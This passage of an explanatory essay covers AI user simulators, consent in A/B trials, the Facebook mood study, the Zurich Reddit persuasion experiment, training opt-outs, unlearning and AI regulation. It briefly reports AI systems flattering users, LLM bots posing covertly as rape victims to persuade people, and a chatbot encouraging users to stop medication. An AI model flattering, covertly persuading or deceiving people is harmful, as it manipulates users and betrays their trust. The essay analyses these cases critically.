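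*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

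A simulated user can spoil a test without affecting the agent's score. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated user gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, so the agent passes without doing the part of the task the test was meant to check.

Simulators can still be useful for comparing models. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users ranked assistants much as people did, though only for maths tutoring and writing documents. But simulators need to be more realistic when they are part of a learning loop. If simulated users complain too little, each update trains the model on too few complaints, and the error can grow from round to round. Simulated users also won't get used to chatty recipes or lose trust over several months unless somebody programs them to.

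A company could check its simulation by starting from an old checkpoint and seeing whether the simulated updates reproduce the changes that real users caused. Until the simulation passes such a check, finding a problem with the model is more informative than finding none. If the model learns to flatter simulated users, staff have found a weakness they can investigate, but if it doesn't, the simulated users may just have been harder to flatter than real people.

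## Consent, privacy and law

Consent is an issue when the users are real rather than simulated. *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* notes that companies run most studies on their customers without consent to the particular study.

### Whether a random trial needs consent

*New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (Meyer, 2015) defends many of these studies. Its example is a chief executive who wonders whether employees would save more for retirement if their yearly letter told them what colleagues of the same age save. The executive could send the new letter to everybody on a hunch and never learn whether it helped. If sending everybody either letter would be acceptable, then sending each letter to a random half should be acceptable too. Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the feeling that running the trial is worse than acting on the hunch.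 People never consented to the unknown effects of a change made on a hunch either, and the faulty GPT‑4o update shows how many people one company's misjudged change can reach.

Meyer's argument covers only low-risk trials in which a company studies the effects of its own practices on people who stand to benefit from the answer. It doesn't cover trials that answer an unrelated scientific question or look for ways to get more money out of users. It also applies only when asking for consent would spoil the result, not when asking would just be inconvenient. She wants people outside the project to review qualifying trials beforehand, and companies to tell the participants afterwards.

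*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. People often approved of giving everyone policy A or giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of a random trial to find out which was better.

In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argue that the apparent aversion comes from comparing average ratings. Suppose half the participants rate policy A at 5 and policy B at 1, and the other half do the reverse. Both policies average 3. If everyone rates a trial comparing them as low as the policy they like least, the trial averages 1, although nobody objects to experimenting as such. When they corrected for this in seven of the nine scenarios, the aversion disappeared. A further reanalysis still found some aversion, so it probably exists in some situations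 but isn't universal.

The ethical argument depends on whether both versions would be acceptable for everybody, not on how common the illusion is. Short and long recipes clearly are acceptable. A version that tries to change people's moods or opinions without their knowledge may not be, and choosing at random who gets it doesn't make it more acceptable.

### Facebook's experiment on moods

In January 2012 Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed for a week. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel experiments. One hid some of friends' positive posts, and the other hid some of their negative posts. Each time a person loaded the feed, every post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person's user number. For the control groups,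 Facebook left out a similar share of posts at random.

Software then counted the emotional words in people's own posts. When the feed contained fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. These differences are far too small to notice in a single person. Counting words is also a crude way to measure mood, because the software can count "not happy" as positive.

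"Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks" claimed that the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, and that accepting the policy constituted "informed consent for this research". The claim of consent is weak because informed consent normally means that people know a study is taking place, understand roughly what it will do to them, and can refuse. Users had accepted the policy when they opened their accounts, perhaps years earlier, and it gave them no way to decline this experiment.

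Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that the study fell outside its ethics programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. As a private company, Facebook had no duty to follow the federal rules on human research. Verma explained this in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, written for the journal that had published the study. He defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

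*Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* recounts that the researchers defended themselves by pointing out that an algorithm always filters the feed, that they had hidden little, and that people could still find every hidden post on their friends' pages. Meyer argues something similar, and thinks a company with evidence that its product may be making people unhappy ought to investigate. But she also thinks the researchers should have sought an ethics review and told the participants afterwards. Facebook later admitted it had gone about the study the wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

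### The Zurich experiment on persuasion

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich had language models argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. Its members post an opinion, invite others to dispute it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The forum bans AI-generated comments, and the researchers did not disclose that they were posting them.

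According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the system assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised one, another model first read up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, had a language model choose the best in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner after a delay that averaged about 15 minutes.

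| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models with personal details | 18% | 13 to 25% |
| Models that saw only the post | 17% | 12 to 23% |
| Model trained on past successes | 9% | 5 to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2 to 3% |

The gap between the models and the human users is large, but it was measured on only 478 of the 1,061 posts the researchers commented on, because they dropped every post that its author had deleted. The Decoder gives totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%. The profiling invaded people's privacy the most but made no measurable difference.

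The accounts also used false identities. According to the forum's moderators, one posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some personal identity or experience. The researchers who ran the accounts had told at least some of the models to disregard ethical implications. They read every comment before it was posted to make sure it wasn't harmful, but evidently didn't consider it harmful to pose as a rape victim.

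The moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025. The researchers, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university at first called the risks minimal and said suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The university then told 404 Media that the results would not be published. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team apologised.

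It is still unclear who was responsible. The draft cites approval from the university's ethics committee. According to Swissinfo, the committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers inform participants as much as possible and obey Reddit's rules. The university says the lead researcher had left before the study began. Ethics committees offer participants little protection if they only give advice and never check whether researchers follow it.

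Meyer's argument doesn't cover this case, because secretly posting comments from invented rape survivors would not have been acceptable as a policy for the whole forum. The claim that secrecy was necessary is also weaker than it looked. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people agreed to take part but weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, without posting anything on the forum. People who know they are in a study may be easier or harder to persuade than people who don't, so neither method answers exactly the question the Zurich team asked, but both come close enough that the extra knowledge hardly justifies the deception. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer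 and Matias condemn the Zurich experiment but defend research that is open about its methods.

### What products tell users about training

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that it would start using chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans to improve its models, if users allowed it. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to choose, and after that they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user agrees and 30 days if not. The change didn't apply to business, government and education accounts, or to developers who use the models through its API.

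Anthropic presented this as a choice, while heise online's *Opt-out required* described it as something users had to object to. Both descriptions fit. The pop-up asked everybody, but users who wanted to refuse had to switch the setting off before they clicked "Accept", according to ICAI's *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*. Agreement obtained this way is better than a clause in the terms of service, but it isn't strong evidence of what people want, because many click "Accept" without reading.

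Other companies' consumer products worked in much the same way in 2025, although such terms change often:

- OpenAI trained on ChatGPT conversations unless the user turned off "Improve the model for everyone". It removed deleted chats within about 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons, and didn't train on business accounts by default.
- Google's Gemini kept chats for 18 months by default, and users could turn the activity setting off. Chats that human reviewers had read could stay for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Google didn't use business customers' Workspace data to train its general models without permission.
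- Cursor could use people's code and prompts for training unless they turned on "Privacy Mode", which was the default for team accounts.

Businesses therefore got the more private default, probably because they have lawyers and can take their money elsewhere.

ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' policies, reports that the Anthropic policy in force from January 2026 lets the company train on conversations submitted as feedback or flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic keeps feedback for five years. Someone who has opted out and then clicks thumbs-down on a bad answer about her divorce may not realise that she has submitted the conversation as feedback.

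These settings also govern only what a company does with a person's chats afterwards, not whether it experiments on her. A user who has turned everything off can still be placed in an A/B test of a warmer or more persuasive model, and the company does not have to tell her.

### Why training is hard to undo

A company can't easily remove what a model has learned from a chat, even after deleting the chat from its servers. Anthropic promises only that it won't use a deleted conversation for future training, and ICAI notes that opting out doesn't remove data the company has already used.

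Training changes the weights in many small steps. If θ₀ is the starting model, xₜ the data used at step t, g the change that those data call for, and η the size of each step, the final model is

θ_T = θ₀ + η[g(x₁, θ₀) + g(x₂, θ₁) + … + g(x_T, θ_{T−1})].

If a user wants the company to remove x₂, the only exact remedy is to go back to θ₁ and repeat every later step without it. Subtracting the second term isn't enough, even if the company saved it, because x₂ changed θ₂, which affected the third term, which changed θ₃, and so on. For a product with a five-hour cycle, removing a chat from 90 days ago would mean redoing about 430 updates. The later users' reactions would also be unsuitable for those updates, because they were reactions to models that had learned from the deleted chat.

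Approximate methods need less computation. A developer can train the model further so that it stops reproducing a particular text, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains, and the extra training may damage related knowledge. A company can also divide its users into 20 groups, train a separate model on each group's data and combine the models' answers. It then has to retrain only one model when a user asks for deletion, but running 20 large language models for every reply would be far too expensive.

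It is easier to keep a user's personal data in a stored memory, or in extra weights for that user alone, than to remove it from the shared weights later. But if the company has also trained a reward model on that user's ratings, the ratings may still influence every model later trained with that reward model.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. All of the following must hold:

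1. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting what somebody does.
2. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It covers every kind of AI system that the Act regulates, including ordinary chatbots and coding assistants. But its conditions are hard to meet. Persuading somebody that physics teachers deserve higher pay is hardly a significant harm, so much of what the Zurich bots did might have been lawful under this article even if a company had done it. A chatbot that encourages a user to stop taking medication would easily meet the fourth condition. It is less clear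 whether a model uses a "purposefully" manipulative technique if it learned to flatter from people's ratings and nobody designed it to. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules won't be enough either, and want audits of how such systems make themselves seem credible.

Two other provisions deal directly with models that keep learning, but they apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which biased outputs could influence later inputs. Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants, recruiters interview only the top ten, and the tool then trains on who did well. If it was wrong to rank someone eleventh, it will get no data that could correct the mistake. A developer could meet part of this duty by having recruiters also interview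 a few randomly chosen applicants, just as the cooking assistant sometimes writes in the less popular style.

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. Article 43(4) requires another assessment after any substantial modification, but exempts changes that the developer determined in advance and described in the documents for the first assessment. A system that learns from use can therefore be retrained within those limits without a new assessment. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the developer carries out the assessment itself, which makes the requirement less of an obstacle.

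Both provisions were due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The EU has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, the provisions will cover a hiring tool built on a language model but not an ordinary chatbot or coding assistant that uses the same model.

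### Medical devices in the US and companions in China

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar exemption for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan along with the device, and once the FDA has authorised it, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

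For a device that looks for skin cancer in photographs, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on pictures from new clinics, provided it still catches at least 95% of cancers in a fixed test set and does no worse on dark skin than before. A plan that said only "The model will improve from user feedback" would be far too vague. The guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically, so it doesn't rule out devices that learn continuously, but somebody has to set the limits before the learning starts. Setting limits in advance would be sensible for chatbots too, but the FDA's rules don't require it unless a company intends its chatbot to diagnose or treat disease.

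China has gone further on consent, at least in its written rules. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, such as AI companions. The draft barred companies from training on users' interactions unless they obtained separate consent or another law allowed it. Separate consent means agreement to that particular use, so accepting the general terms would not have counted. The final rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, may differ from the draft, and their Chinese text determines what consent companies need.

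In either form, whether the rules apply to a service depends on how it behaves. A coding assistant that only writes code falls outside the draft's definition, while a general chatbot could fall within it if it takes on a character and keeps a lonely user company. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents as the rules approached.
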